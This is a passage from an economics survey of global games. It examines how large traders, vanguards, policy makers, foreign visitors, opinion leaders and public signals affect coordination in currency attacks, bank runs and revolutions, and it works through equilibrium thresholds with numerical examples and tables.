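where A is the share of the money that joins the attack. Attacking costs c, mostly the interest a trader pays to borrow the currency she sells. An attacker gets 1 − c if the peg falls and −c if it survives, and a trader who holds back gets 0. The large trader sees θ with noise σ_L and the small traders see it with noise σ_F.

Above θ = 1 the peg falls without an attack, and below 0 it survives even if everyone attacks. Between these values, the traders would all gain by attacking together. If there are only small traders, the one at the cut-off treats every share of attackers as equally likely, so he gives the attack a chance θ of succeeding and breaks even at θ = c. If c is 0.4, the traders don't attack when θ is between 0 and 0.4, even though a joint attack would succeed.

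### When nobody sees the large trader's position

Corsetti and colleagues prove that when all traders choose at the same time, only one outcome is rationalizable, with one cut-off for the large trader and another for the small ones. As the errors shrink, both cut-offs approach the state at which the peg falls, and this state depends on who is better informed.

If the large trader is far better informed, the small traders can rely on her to attack whenever her money would make the attack succeed. With her help, a small trader at the cut-off believes the attack will succeed with probability θ/(1 − w). Setting this equal to c gives θ = c(1 − w), so a large trader with half the money lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.20.

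If the large speculator is far worse informed than the small traders, they can't rely on her. She attacks when she thinks success is at least 40% likely, so at the threshold she attacks with probability 60%. A small trader there needs both her and enough other small traders to attack. The break-even condition becomes 0.6 × θ/0.5 = 0.4, and the threshold θ falls only to 0.33.

A badly informed trader with a tenth of the money doesn't change the overall chance that an attack succeeds. At θ = 0.4, an attack needs 56% of the small traders if she joins and 67% if she doesn't. The chances of reaching those shares are 44% and 33%. Since she attacks 60% of the time, the overall chance of success is 40%, the same as if the better-informed small traders held all the money. The two chances are equal whenever w is no larger than c.

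When errors are very small, a large trader never makes the peg safer than it would be without her, and better information always makes her more dangerous to it. A slight increase in her size may have no effect, and Corsetti and colleagues cannot rule out that it sometimes strengthens the peg. They find no general answer for larger errors. The large trader may misread a weak peg and stay out, so the peg survives when it would have fallen if small traders had held all the money. A referee suggested that a badly informed large trader might even make small traders more cautious. Corsetti and colleagues found no such case in the simulations, but they call the results inconclusive.

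### When the large trader moves first

The second version has two periods. Traders may attack in either, waiting costs nothing, and nobody can reverse an attack. A small trader waits, because he is too small to influence anyone and may learn something. The large trader goes first because her attack may bring in the others. Small traders need two cut-offs, one for when she has attacked and one for when she has not.

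If the large speculator is far better informed than her followers, they copy her whatever their own signals. Her attack is close to proof that the peg will fall, since in equilibrium she predicts their response correctly. She therefore attacks whenever θ is above 0, and the peg falls. If she does not attack, the peg survives unless θ is above 1. These results do not depend on her size.

If she is far worse informed than the small traders, they learn almost nothing about θ from her move, but they do learn whether her money is part of the attack. They need θ to be above c(1 − w) if she attacks, and above 1 − (1 − w)(1 − c) if she does not.

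The table gives the thresholds for c = 0.4 as the small traders' errors shrink to zero. The rows for equal information assume normally distributed errors of the same size.

| Large trader | Peg falls when θ is above, if she has half the money | The same, if she has a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Unseen, far worse informed | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Unseen, equally well informed | 0.25 | 0.39 |
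| Unseen, far better informed | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Attacks in full view, far worse informed | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Holds back in full view, far worse informed | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Attacks in full view, far better informed | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back in full view, far better informed | 1 | 1 |

For a trader with a tenth of the money, information alone or visibility alone moves the threshold by at most 0.06. With both, she can decide the outcome at every θ between 0 and 1.

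In this model, publishing an informed trader's position gives her far more power over the peg, which matters for disclosure rules. After the turmoil of 1998, regulators asked banks and hedge funds to publish more about their positions. They hoped this would make markets calmer, because funds might avoid large risky positions if they had to reveal them.

Corsetti and colleagues also assume that the large trader wants the peg to fall and wants to be seen. But a pension fund with shares in the country would prefer no attack, though it might join one it thought likely to succeed. A speculator may also hide her trades while building her position, because prices would otherwise move against her.

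### Visibility without size

Kyriazis and Lou argue that a visible player can set off an attack without being powerful. Their leader contributes only 1/n, which vanishes as the group grows, yet she keeps her influence. Corsetti and colleagues had already found this for a trader who is much better informed, but they study only equilibria in cut-off strategies for the version in which the large trader moves first. Kyriazis and Lou qualify this result, arguing that if small traders are well informed and may misjudge one another, they may fail to join the large trader, who may then stay out of an attack that would have been profitable.

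They make this argument in words, without solving the currency game, but the method they use for their own game supports it. Suppose the large trader knows θ exactly. Small traders believe that she attacks at every positive θ, and each expects the others to join only on signals above k. Let θ* be the lowest state at which her attack would then succeed, and let y = k/σ_F. A small trader with signal k has learned from her attack that θ is positive, so he gives it a chance θ*/[(1 − w)Φ(y)] of succeeding. He breaks even when

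θ* = (1 − w)cΦ(y).

At θ*, the share of small traders with signals above k must also be just large enough, which requires

θ* = k − σ_F Φ⁻¹(cΦ(y)).

If both equations hold for some k, small traders can justify holding back on signals below k, and the large trader can justify staying out at any θ between 0 and θ*. With c at 0.4, the equations have a solution if σ_F is no more than about 0.25(1 − w). When the large trader has a tenth of the money, this limit is 0.23, which is a large error when the range in dispute runs from 0 to 1.

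As the small traders' errors shrink, θ* approaches c(1 − w), the threshold for a well-informed large trader whom nobody sees. So when small traders are well informed, their rationality alone does not guarantee that the large trader benefits from being visible. In equilibrium, a trader with a tenth of the money does as well as one with half, but size matters again when beliefs may be wrong. The attack might then not happen in states up to 0.36 for the smaller trader, compared with 0.20 for the larger one.

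As in the leader's game, this failure depends on small traders misjudging her. Kyriazis and Lou add that small traders might also attack after she declines to, but here too that cannot happen if everyone expects cut-offs. For small traders to attack then, θ would have to be above 1 − (1 − w)(1 − c), which is 0.46 for the smaller trader, and she never declines when θ is that high.

### A large creditor in a bank run

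Kyriazis and Lou briefly extend the argument to bank runs, referring to the model in Goldstein and Pauzner's *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005). Here acting means leaving one's money in the bank, and a high θ means the bank's investments are likely to pay off.

Each depositor puts one unit in a bank, which invests it in a project. The project returns R with probability p(θ) and nothing otherwise, but the bank can end it early and recover the original unit. The bank promises somewhat more than one unit to anyone who withdraws early, until the money runs out. Some depositors need cash early. The others can wait and share what is left, but they may run because they expect others to run. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that when depositors see θ with small errors, there is only one equilibrium, in which patient depositors run if θ is below a threshold and wait if it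 is above.

For example, let the bank promise 1.1 units, R be 3, and a quarter of depositors need cash early. Suppose depositors are risk-averse and value an amount x at 1 − e^(−1.2x). If all the patient depositors waited, waiting would be best whenever the project had at least a 76% chance of success. But Goldstein and Pauzner's formula implies that patient depositors run whenever the chance is below 91%. Runs when the chance is between 76% and 91% are panics, and a trusted leader might prevent them.

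Kyriazis and Lou suggest that, in equilibrium, a large, visible creditor would leave her money in the bank because the smaller creditors would copy her. But if she fears that they will run even after seeing her stay, she may run herself. This argument is by analogy with their own game, and neither paper proves it for a bank.

Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors are all small and equally well informed, and they choose at the same time. Their incentives also differ from those in the leader's game. A bank that promises 1.1 units can pay 91% of its depositors, and the advantage of running is greatest when exactly that many run. If more run, the advantage shrinks, because a depositor who runs may get nothing, while one who waits certainly gets nothing. Strategic complementarity therefore fails when nearly everyone runs. The round-by-round elimination used for the leader's game relies on complementarity,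 so Goldstein and Pauzner needed a new proof, with uniformly distributed errors, to show that the equilibrium is unique.

Other models do include a large lender. Stadler and Schuele (2005), in *Signalling Effects of a Large Player in a Global Game of Creditor Coordination*, let one large creditor move before many small ones. Her influence depends on her relative size and the precision of her information, and they derive conditions under which the small creditors copy her. Pagratis (2003), in *Co-ordination Failure and the Role of Banks*, models a distressed firm whose bank is well, but not perfectly, informed and whose other creditors are small.

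When all creditors decide at once, size and information again have separate effects. *The Influence of Large Creditors on Creditor Coordination* finds that the smaller a borrower's large creditor is, the more exposed the borrower is to premature foreclosure. *Wholesale Funding, Coordination, and Credit Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2013) finds that a large creditor is sure to reduce the risk only if she is better informed. Models of lending therefore give some support to the claim that a large creditor has influence, but the claim that well-informed depositors could undermine that influence in a bank run still rests on the analogy.

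### What a revolutionary vanguard can show

Kyriazis and Lou also mention a revolutionary vanguard, a small group that attacks a regime first and so inspires other citizens to join. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) describes a different kind of vanguard. It knows nothing that citizens do not, and its members do not count towards the number needed to overthrow the government, so it can influence the outcome only through actions that citizens see.

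Its violence can still inform people, because guerrillas depend on the population for shelter, recruits and intelligence. The amount of violence is

v = e + θ + η,

where e is the vanguard's effort, θ is the average level of discontent and η is luck. Citizens cannot see e, but in equilibrium they guess it correctly, so v − e gives them all the same noisy reading of θ. Kyriazis and Lou's leader reveals what she knows by choosing to act. The vanguard reveals something it does not know itself, through how well its attacks go.

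Citizen i's own discontent is x_i = θ + ε_i. It measures how much he would gain from a change of regime, and it is also a clue to how others feel. The revolution succeeds if at least a share T of citizens join, and joining costs k. Part of the gain goes only to those who took part. If γ is that part, he joins when

γx_i × (his estimate of the chance of success) ≥ k.

A citizen who expects to be alone will not join the revolution, however angry he is, because the attempt would certainly fail. As Bueno de Mesquita points out, the game therefore lacks one of the two dominance regions of a global game. It always has an equilibrium in which nobody joins, and Bueno de Mesquita assumes that violence cannot move a society out of it.

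In the other equilibrium, citizens join if their discontent is above a cut-off, which falls when violence is higher than they expected. With a higher cut-off, the citizen on the margin is angrier and thinks others are angrier too, but fewer people join. If violence is too low, the citizen on the margin would not find the risk worth taking at any cut-off, so nobody joins. At a critical level of violence, participation jumps from zero to a sizeable share of the population.

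Suppose T is 0.3, k and γ are 1, citizens initially expect average discontent to be 1, and every source of variation has a standard deviation of 1. The next table shows what happens if average discontent is actually 0.8 and only the vanguard's luck changes.

| Violence minus expected effort | Citizens join if their discontent is above | Share who join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | No cut-off works | 0% | No uprising |
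| 1.2 | 1.41 | 27% | Uprising fails |
| 1.6 | 1.17 | 36% | Government falls |

In the middle row, a citizen at the cut-off believes the revolution has a 71% chance of succeeding. He joins because he has so much to gain, but the vanguard's luck has led him to overestimate how discontented the country is. An uprising can therefore fail even though citizens predict one another's strategies correctly. By contrast, in the leader's game, if the leader is exactly informed, nobody who follows her in equilibrium loses by doing so.

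An uprising can also fail because the state is strong. Bueno de Mesquita's example is Russia, where an uprising failed in 1905 and another succeeded in 1917. By 1917, the First World War had weakened the government's ability to punish rebels (k) and to withstand them (T). He argues that this, rather than a change in what people expected of one another, probably explains the different outcomes, since people were willing to rise both times. The model fits these events, but he does not test it against other explanations.

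Attacks that succeed more than citizens expected make revolution more likely, but on average the vanguard gains nothing from its effort. Citizens expect the effort and allow for it when they interpret the violence, so the violence is as likely to fall short of their expectations as to exceed them. The vanguard would do better if it could credibly promise to make only a minimal effort. It cannot, because citizens who expected more effort would take little violence as a sign that the government was popular.

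This result concerns only the information that violence conveys. Vanguards may also reward supporters, threaten opponents or show how they would govern. *Vanguards in revolution* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2019) distinguishes Leninist and "early-riser" ideas of the vanguard, and studies how the vanguard uses coercion against citizens and how the state tries to limit the vanguard's influence.

Bueno de Mesquita's model also predicts that a vanguard uses violence only where citizens are already prepared to join an uprising, since it would be wasted elsewhere. Such societies would be more likely to have a revolution even without a vanguard. Finding more revolutions where vanguards are active is therefore weak evidence that vanguards cause them.

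## Leaders whose aims differ from their followers'

The large speculator and the revolutionary vanguard wanted others to join them, but a central bank defending a currency peg or a government facing protests wants people to hold back. Such a leader usually knows its own strength better than they do, and it often moves first, by raising interest rates, taxing capital outflows or hiring more police. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, show that the effect of such a move can depend entirely on how others expect to interpret it.

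### Raising the cost of an attack

In this model, a policy maker defends a regime, such as a currency peg, against very many small speculators. Acting means attacking the regime, and A is the share of speculators who attack. θ is the regime's strength, so a high θ discourages acting, whereas in the leader's game it encourages acting. The policy maker gives up the regime if A exceeds θ. A speculator who attacks gets 1 − r if the regime falls and −r if it survives, and one who holds back gets 0.

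The policy maker knows θ, while each speculator sees it with an error of standard deviation σ. Before they choose, she can publicly raise r above its baseline, which lowers her payoff by C(r). Her payoff is θ − A − C(r) if she keeps the regime and −C(r) if she gives it up.

Suppose first that she cannot change r. The game is then the same as the earlier currency attack with only small traders, except that r is the cost of attacking and a higher θ makes the regime stronger. The regime falls whenever θ is below 1 − r, so the threshold is 0.6 when r is 0.4 and 0.5 when r is 0.5.

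This calculation treats r as fixed before anyone knows θ, so it doesn't show that a policy maker in trouble should raise r. If she chooses r after learning θ, speculators can also infer something about the regime from her choice.

### Never intervening

The game has an equilibrium in which the policy maker never raises r. Speculators attack if their signals are below a fixed cut-off, whatever she does. Raising r would lower her payoff without affecting the attack, so she leaves it at its baseline at every θ, and the regime falls when θ is below 1 − r, as before.

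With normal errors, σ = 0.1 and a baseline r of 0.4, speculators attack when their signals are below 0.625, and the regime falls when its strength is below 0.6. A policy maker whose regime has strength 0.5 would keep it if speculators were a little less aggressive, but she cannot make them so.

### Intervening in the middle

In other equilibria, speculators stop attacking altogether if she raises r to a particular level r*, and ignore any smaller rise. Suppose raising r to r* lowers her payoff by 0.2. If θ is below 0.2, keeping the regime is worth less to her than she would lose by raising r, so she lets it fall. If θ is high, few speculators would attack anyway, and their attack would lower her payoff by less than 0.2. She therefore intervenes only when the regime's strength is between θ* and θ**.

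Three conditions determine the range. At θ*, the regime is worth exactly what the intervention costs:

θ* = C(r*).

At θ**, the share who would attack if she did nothing equals that cost. If speculators who see no intervention attack on signals below x*, this means

Φ((x* − θ**)/σ) = C(r*).

Finally, a speculator with signal x* who sees no intervention must be indifferent. He knows that θ is either below θ*, in which case the regime falls, or above θ**, in which case it survives. The chance of a fall, given that she has not intervened, must equal r:

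[1 − Φ((x* − θ*)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) + Φ((x* − θ**)/σ)] = r.

In the example, the second term in the denominator is 0.2, so the first must be 0.2 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.133. This puts x* at 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.111 = 0.311, and θ** at 0.311 + 0.1 × 0.842 = 0.395. The regime now falls only when θ is below 0.2, and policy makers intervene when θ is between 0.2 and 0.395.

| Strength θ | She never intervenes | Her payoff | Speculators stop at r* | Her payoff |
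|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Regime falls | 0 | Regime falls | 0 |
| 0.30 | Regime falls | 0 | She intervenes and nobody attacks | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | Regime falls | 0 | She does nothing and 8% attack | 0.37 |
| 0.70 | 23% attack and fail | 0.47 | She does nothing and almost nobody attacks | 0.70 |

Policy makers with strengths of 0.45 and 0.7 gain most, although they never intervene. Some weaker policy makers do intervene, so speculators who see no intervention and have fairly high signals can conclude that the regime is probably strong.

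The same construction works for any r* that costs between 0 and 0.6, so there is a continuum of these equilibria.

| Cost of r* | Regime falls below | Who intervenes, σ = 0.1 | Who intervenes, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.49 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Only 0.60 | Only 0.60 |

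Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap. If speculators will refrain from attacking only after an intervention costing 0.4, one costing 0.2 will not stop them, and a policy maker at 0.3 loses the regime. She cannot choose the equilibrium with the less costly intervention, because which equilibrium holds depends on what speculators expect one another to do.

### Why the same move permits several reactions

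When the policy maker intervenes in the example, everyone learns that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.395, and everyone knows that everyone has learned it. In that range the regime falls if all speculators attack and survives if none do. Her intervention rules out both dominance regions, so speculators can respond by attacking or by holding back.

This effect requires both signalling and coordination. If a single speculator controlled all the money, the policy maker could still signal, but the speculator would have no one to coordinate with. He could bring down any regime with θ below 1 on his own, so with very small errors he would attack when θ was below 1 and hold back when it was above 1, whatever the policy maker did. The case with a fixed r shows that coordination alone does not produce the effect either.

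The equilibrium without intervention passes the intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps, the usual check on whether a result depends on strange beliefs. Nobody in that equilibrium sees r rise, so speculators may interpret a rise as they please, but under the criterion they cannot attribute an unexpected move to someone who could not have gained from it. For an unexpected intervention costing 0.2, this rules out policy makers with θ below 0.2 or above about 0.71. Speculators with low signals can still believe that θ is under 0.6, and those with high signals that it is over 0.6, so they have no reason to change their behaviour.

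Angeletos and colleagues also let each speculator see r with a private error. If the error has a small upper limit, it makes little difference, because equilibrium policy jumps from the baseline to r* and speculators can tell which of the two she chose even from an imprecise reading. They also consider a case in which any reading is possible after any policy, and a small fraction of speculators receive readings unrelated to what she did. Speculators are then never certain about θ, and Bayes' rule determines all their beliefs because no move counts as unexpected. Several equilibria remain. A speculator with a high reading thinks that θ is probably in the middle range and that others probably have high readings too. If he expects them to attack less when their readings are high, he also attacks less.

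The speculators' payoffs also don't have to depend on r. The policy maker could simply burn money in public. An announcement that costs nothing is different, because a policy maker too weak to be saved could make it too. The pattern of intervention is less robust. If every policy maker valued survival equally, instead of valuing it more when the regime is strong, the weakest of those who could be saved would intervene.

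### Why a leader with shared goals escapes the trap

In the leader's game, followers with noisy information have only one equilibrium response to the leader's move, whereas the policy maker's game has several equilibria. The policy maker, like the leader, decides by forecasting the response, and each of her equilibria is based on a different forecast. Kyriazis and Lou therefore cannot explain the difference by saying that later behaviour affects the opening move only in the leader's game.

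The difference comes from what the first mover gains by acting when the others ignore her. The policy maker gains nothing, so if speculators ignore her interventions, she never intervenes. Speculators then never see an intervention that might change their minds, and the equilibrium without intervention persists. The leader would still act at a high enough θ even if followers ignored her, and her move would then give them a reason to join her.

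### What an observer can still predict

A model with a continuum of equilibria can still make predictions if some statements are true in all of them. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, look for such statements in a more general version of the game.

The policy maker can work out exactly how many speculators will attack, so she never intervenes if the regime would fall anyway. Speculators who see her intervene therefore know that the regime will survive, and none of them attacks. Since every successful intervention stops the attack completely, she chooses the smallest one that works, so in any given equilibrium all types of policy maker who intervene choose the same level, r*.

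A round-by-round elimination, like the one used for ordinary global games, then limits which policy makers can intervene. A very strong policy maker has no reason to intervene, so speculators with very high signals hold back even when they see no intervention. This means slightly weaker policy makers don't need to intervene either, so speculators with slightly lower signals also hold back, and so on down to θ**. A second elimination starts from speculators with very low signals, who are sure to attack if they see no intervention, and shows which regimes must fall.

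The model predicts that stronger regimes are never more likely to fall than weaker ones, and that only policy makers of intermediate strength intervene. In the example, an intervention costing 0.2 or more must come from a policy maker whose strength is between 0.2 and 0.6. As speculators' information improves, intervention becomes rarer and vanishes in the limit, but the outcome remains undetermined. When their errors are tiny, almost no policy maker intervenes, yet a regime of strength 0.3 may stand or fall.

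Given this last prediction, someone studying real crises might see hardly any interventions and wrongly conclude that they did not matter. In the model, the mere possibility that a policy maker of strength 0.2 would intervene protects the one at 0.3.

The predictions depend on speculators observing θ with small errors. If everyone knew θ exactly, a policy maker with θ = 0.5 might make any intervention costing up to 0.5 or none at all, the regime could fall at any θ up to 1, and stronger regimes might fall while weaker ones survived. Angeletos and Pavan exclude equilibria in which even arbitrarily strong policy makers intervene, because they find it implausible that every speculator who sees no intervention would attack, however high his signal of θ.

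### Who gains from being able to signal

A policy maker could avoid the multiplicity by committing to a fixed r before learning θ. Angeletos and Pavan find that she would want to commit only if she expected to be strong. A weak policy maker can only gain from the option to intervene, since she would lose the regime without it.

A strong policy maker can lose from having the option to intervene. Suppose σ is 1 and the other numbers are unchanged. Speculators who see no intervention then attack on signals up to 1.31, compared with 0.85 if she had no such option. Their signals about θ are so imprecise that they take her inaction as a sign that the regime may be hopeless. A policy maker with θ = 2, whose regime is in no danger, intervenes to avoid this suspicion, which lowers her payoff by 0.2 to 1.80. Without the option, she would have faced a 13% attack and kept 1.87. This cannot happen when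 the errors in speculators' signals are small.

Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, compares the equilibria, assuming the errors are uniform between −σ and σ. If σ is at most (1 − r)/(2r), a costlier r* makes many policy makers worse off and none better off. If σ is larger, a costlier r* hurts policy makers who intervene but helps some stronger ones who do not, because speculators become less inclined to attack when they see no intervention. For r = 0.4 the boundary is 0.75, so policy makers gain only if the errors are very large.

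Lukyanov says that signalling harms the weak in the second case, but his result compares a costly signal with a less costly one. We can also compare signalling with no signalling. When r* costs 0.6, the range of policy makers who intervene shrinks to a single point, and every other policy maker gets what she would get if nobody could intervene. Compared with that outcome, signalling harms nobody if σ is 0.75 or less. If σ is larger, it harms some of the strong, while those it saves from collapse still gain.

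Lukyanov also suggests that a harsh defence can look like fear and provoke an attack, but in the equilibria he compares, nobody attacks after an intervention. Angeletos and colleagues describe equilibria in which speculators would respond to a higher r by attacking more, but the policy maker anticipates this and leaves r alone. For a defence to actually provoke an attack, a model would need something these leave out, such as a shock that arrives after the policy maker has moved.

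### A defence that nobody sees

Opposed aims can produce several equilibria even when the leader sends no signal. In *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026), a large investor who wants a peg to survive decides whether to defend it at the same moment as small traders decide whether to attack. The traders do not see his choice, so they learn nothing from it. He sees only a noisy signal of θ and defends when it is in a middle range, because his money would be wasted if it were lower and the peg would be safe without him if it were higher.

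When the traders are more cautious, his money would decide the outcome in a wider range of states, so he is more willing to defend the peg. Expecting a defence in turn makes the traders more cautious. Lukyanov and Yosifov prove, with computer-checked bounds, that one set of parameters has exactly three equilibria in cut-off strategies. Without his help, the peg would collapse if its strength were below 0.004 in the first equilibrium, 0.044 in the second and 0.081 in the third. He sometimes defends in the first two equilibria and never in the third.

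Corsetti and colleagues found a single equilibrium when a large trader's move was hidden. Their trader wanted the peg to fall and attacked on every signal below a cut-off. The investor here acts only on intermediate signals, which allows more than one equilibrium. The example is fairly special, because attacking costs 92% of what a successful attack pays and the three thresholds lie close together.

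### Visitors who back likely survivors

Malis and Smith (2019), in *A global game of diplomacy*, study a first mover who also wants a regime to survive, and find one equilibrium instead of many. A foreign leader decides whether to pay a state visit to an incumbent whose citizens may rebel. If she visits, he rewards her with a concession such as an arms purchase or a military base if he survives, but her reputation suffers if he falls. Malis and Smith's example is US relations with the Somoza regime in Nicaragua. American support continued covertly until the regime fell in 1979, but top-level visits stopped after 1973.

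Each citizen gains by joining a rebellion that succeeds and loses by joining one that fails. As before, θ is the regime's strength, and the regime falls if the share of citizens who rebel is at least θ. If the visitor knows θ exactly and brings no material aid, she visits whenever θ is above 0, and nobody rebels after a visit, so the incumbent survives.

The proof resembles the argument about hesitation in the leader's game. Suppose citizens sometimes rebelled after a visit, so that incumbents with θ up to 0.3 fell. A visitor who knew this would visit only incumbents with θ above 0.3. Citizens who saw her arrive would then know that the incumbent would survive, so none of them would rebel. But then incumbents with θ between 0 and 0.3 would also survive a visit, and she would want to visit them too, so the only consistent threshold is 0.

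Malis and Smith contrast this with ordinary public information, which can restore multiple equilibria if it is precise. If citizens all see a public reading of θ with a standard deviation of 0.1, their private signals need a standard deviation below about 0.025 to guarantee a single equilibrium. A visit by a perfectly informed leader guarantees one however precise the public reading is. The visitor adjusts her threshold to how citizens respond, whereas the meaning of a fixed public reading doesn't depend on their response. The guarantee holds only in the limit as the visitor's information becomes perfect, and a moderately informed visitor may still leave multiple equilibria.

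A conflict of interest over the outcome does not by itself create a policy trap. The visitor, like the policy maker, wants the regime to survive, while the citizens would rather it fell. But any incumbent who survives rewards the visitor, even if citizens ignore her. She therefore visits strong incumbents as well as middling ones, and her visits are always good news about θ. The policy maker, by contrast, gains from intervening only if the intervention changes what speculators do.

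The result assumes that citizens predict the visitor and one another correctly. Without that assumption, the visit has the same weakness as the large speculator's attack. As citizens' errors shrink, the visitor can justify staying away from any incumbent weaker than 1 − r, where r is the lowest chance of success at which a citizen is willing to rebel.

### Opinion leaders with biases of their own

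All the leaders discussed so far can foresee that their moves will influence others. Loeper, Steiner and Stewart (2012), in *Influential Opinion Leaders*, study a large number of experts, each too unimportant to affect the outcome. The experts choose first. Each follower then sees a private signal and the choices of n randomly drawn experts before choosing. Joint action succeeds if the share of followers who act is above θ, so a high θ again makes acting less attractive.

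People differ in how good the odds must be before they act. Some, called partisans, either always act or never act. Followers know how these biases are distributed among the experts but not any particular expert's bias.

Loeper and colleagues prove that there is one equilibrium in monotone strategies, and that the experts' biases affect it even though followers know about them. Suppose a tenth of each group always acts, a tenth never does, and the remaining followers act if they think success is more likely than not. With no experts to watch, joint action succeeds when θ is below 0.5. Now suppose the remaining experts need only a 25% chance of success, on average, to act, and are far better informed than the followers. The formula in *Influential Opinion Leaders* then gives these thresholds.

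| Experts each follower sees | Joint action succeeds when θ is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.87 |
| Very many | 0.90 |

If the experts needed a 75% chance instead, the threshold would fall by the same amounts, towards 0.10.

Followers are rarely misled, but when they are, it affects whether joint action succeeds. Well-informed experts can nearly always tell whether it will succeed, and when they can, all but the partisans choose accordingly, whatever their bias. Followers are therefore right to treat the experts' choices as evidence about the outcome. Close to the threshold, however, the experts are also unsure, and their choices depend on their biases. Followers, who are less well informed, cannot tell when this is happening. A few more of them act than otherwise would, which moves the threshold. Experts and followers adjust to the new threshold, and it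 moves again.

This influence disappears if followers are much better informed than the experts, because followers can then recognise the doubtful states. It also disappears if followers know each expert's bias, because a disagreement between two non-partisan experts would show that the state was close to the threshold.

Partisans have no such influence, because their choices do not depend on θ, and partisans can even hurt their own side. When hardly any experts always act, a follower who sees some experts act and others refuse attributes the refusals to experts who never act, and takes the actions as a sign of success. Adding people who always act weakens that inference. Loeper and colleagues therefore advise firms to offer opinion leaders a discount but not to pay them to adopt a product. They also cite accounts of the 1989 Leipzig demonstrations, in which small early protests by fairly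 moderate people grew rapidly, while later ones organised by groups with more extreme views did not. This history fits their model, but they do not test the model against other explanations.

Kyriazis and Lou attribute the contrast with their own result mainly to the experts' different preferences, and add that experts' actions do not count towards the outcome. The experts' lack of individual influence may matter more. Suppose that all experts and followers except the partisans act only if they see at least a 60% chance of success, so the two groups want the same thing. Without experts, joint action succeeds when θ is below 0.42. If followers can watch very many well-informed experts, it succeeds only when θ is below 0.10. Each expert who doubts that others will act holds back, because he does not expect anyone to follow him in particular. Kyriazis and Lou's leader acts in the same situation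 because she knows that her followers will copy her.

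## Announcements, public signals and planned disclosure

Everyone in a group can see the leader's move, but members also read the same statistics, watch the same prices and hear the same speeches. Statistics are the simplest case because nobody chooses the figures to win followers, so their meaning does not depend on anyone's strategy.

### Why public news outweighs its accuracy

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study players who each choose a number instead of deciding whether to act. Each wants his number to be close to θ and close to everyone else's, with a weight m on matching the others. All of them see a public signal of precision α, and each also sees a private signal of precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. A player who cared only about θ would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In the only equilibrium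 he gives it

α/(α + (1 − m)β).

If the two signals are equally precise and m is 0.5, the weight is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

The extra weight comes from players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. With equally precise signals, a player's estimate of θ is half public signal and half private signal. He cannot see the others' private signals and predicts them from his own estimate, so his forecast of their average estimate is three-quarters public signal. His forecast of their forecasts is seven-eighths public signal, and so on. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds the same extra weight on public information in a wider class of games.

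This can do harm. In Morris and Shin's model the gains from second-guessing others cancel out across the group, so the group as a whole benefits only from numbers close to θ. If m is 0.75, adding a public signal a tenth as precise as each private one raises the average squared error by about a third. At that value of m, the group is better off with the public signal only if it is at least half as precise as a private one. But whatever the value of m, making an existing public signal more precise does harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as a private one. Svensson (2005) argues in a reply that the model favours transparency.

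### When a public signal brings back several equilibria

Now return to the choice between acting and holding back, with the payoff θ + A − 1. Let y be the public reading of θ. A player whose own estimate is above y suspects that he had a lucky private signal and that most of the others have lower ones. If his estimate is κ, his rank belief is

Φ(√γ (κ − y)), where γ = (α²/β)(α + β)/(α + 2β).

At a cut-off, as before, a player's estimate of θ must equal his rank belief, so κ = Φ(√γ (κ − y)). The right-hand side rises with κ, and its steepest slope is √(γ/2π). If that slope is at most 1, the two sides can meet only once. In their survey, Morris and Shin therefore find a single equilibrium, and a single rationalizable strategy, for every public reading when

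(α²/β)(α + β)/(α + 2β) ≤ 2π ≈ 6.28.

Suppose α is 4, so the public error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If β is also 4, the left-hand side is 2.67 and there is one equilibrium. If β is 1, the left-hand side is 13.3 and there can be several. With a public reading of 0.5, for example, there are three equilibria, in which players act if their estimate of θ is above 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95. Which one they play depends on what they expect of one another. There are several equilibria only if the reading lies between about 0.43 and 0.57. A reading outside that range is good or bad enough to leave only one.

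A public signal can also have a large effect when there is only one equilibrium. If α and β both equal 4 and the public signal falls from 0.5 to 0.49, a player at the cut-off needs a private signal 0.047 higher to stay there. He would need one only 0.01 higher if he weighed the two signals by accuracy alone. Morris and Shin call the ratio of these two increases the publicity multiplier. They cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, when the price per viewer is exceptionally high. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay this price sell goods that people want more when others buy them too, such as computers and beer, rather than goods such as batteries.

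Morris and Shin write that the multiplier is very small when private signals are very accurate. The public signal's total effect is very small in that case, but the ratio of its actual weight to the weight implied by accuracy alone is not. With a public error of 0.5 and private errors of 0.01, accuracy alone would give a change in the public reading 1/2,500 the weight of the same change in a private signal. At the cut-off its weight is about 1/85, roughly 30 times as much.

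A public report can decide the outcome even when a group is well informed. Suppose the private errors are 0.005 and the public error is 0.05, so that a player's own estimate of θ is 99% private signal. If the public reading is 0.45, the group acts only when θ is above about 0.56, and if the reading is 0.55, it acts when θ is above 0.44. At a true θ of 0.5, an error of 0.05 in the report therefore determines whether the group acts, even though each player's private signal is far more accurate than the report. The report barely affects a player's estimate of θ, but he uses it to judge whether the others' signals are more likely to be above or below his own.

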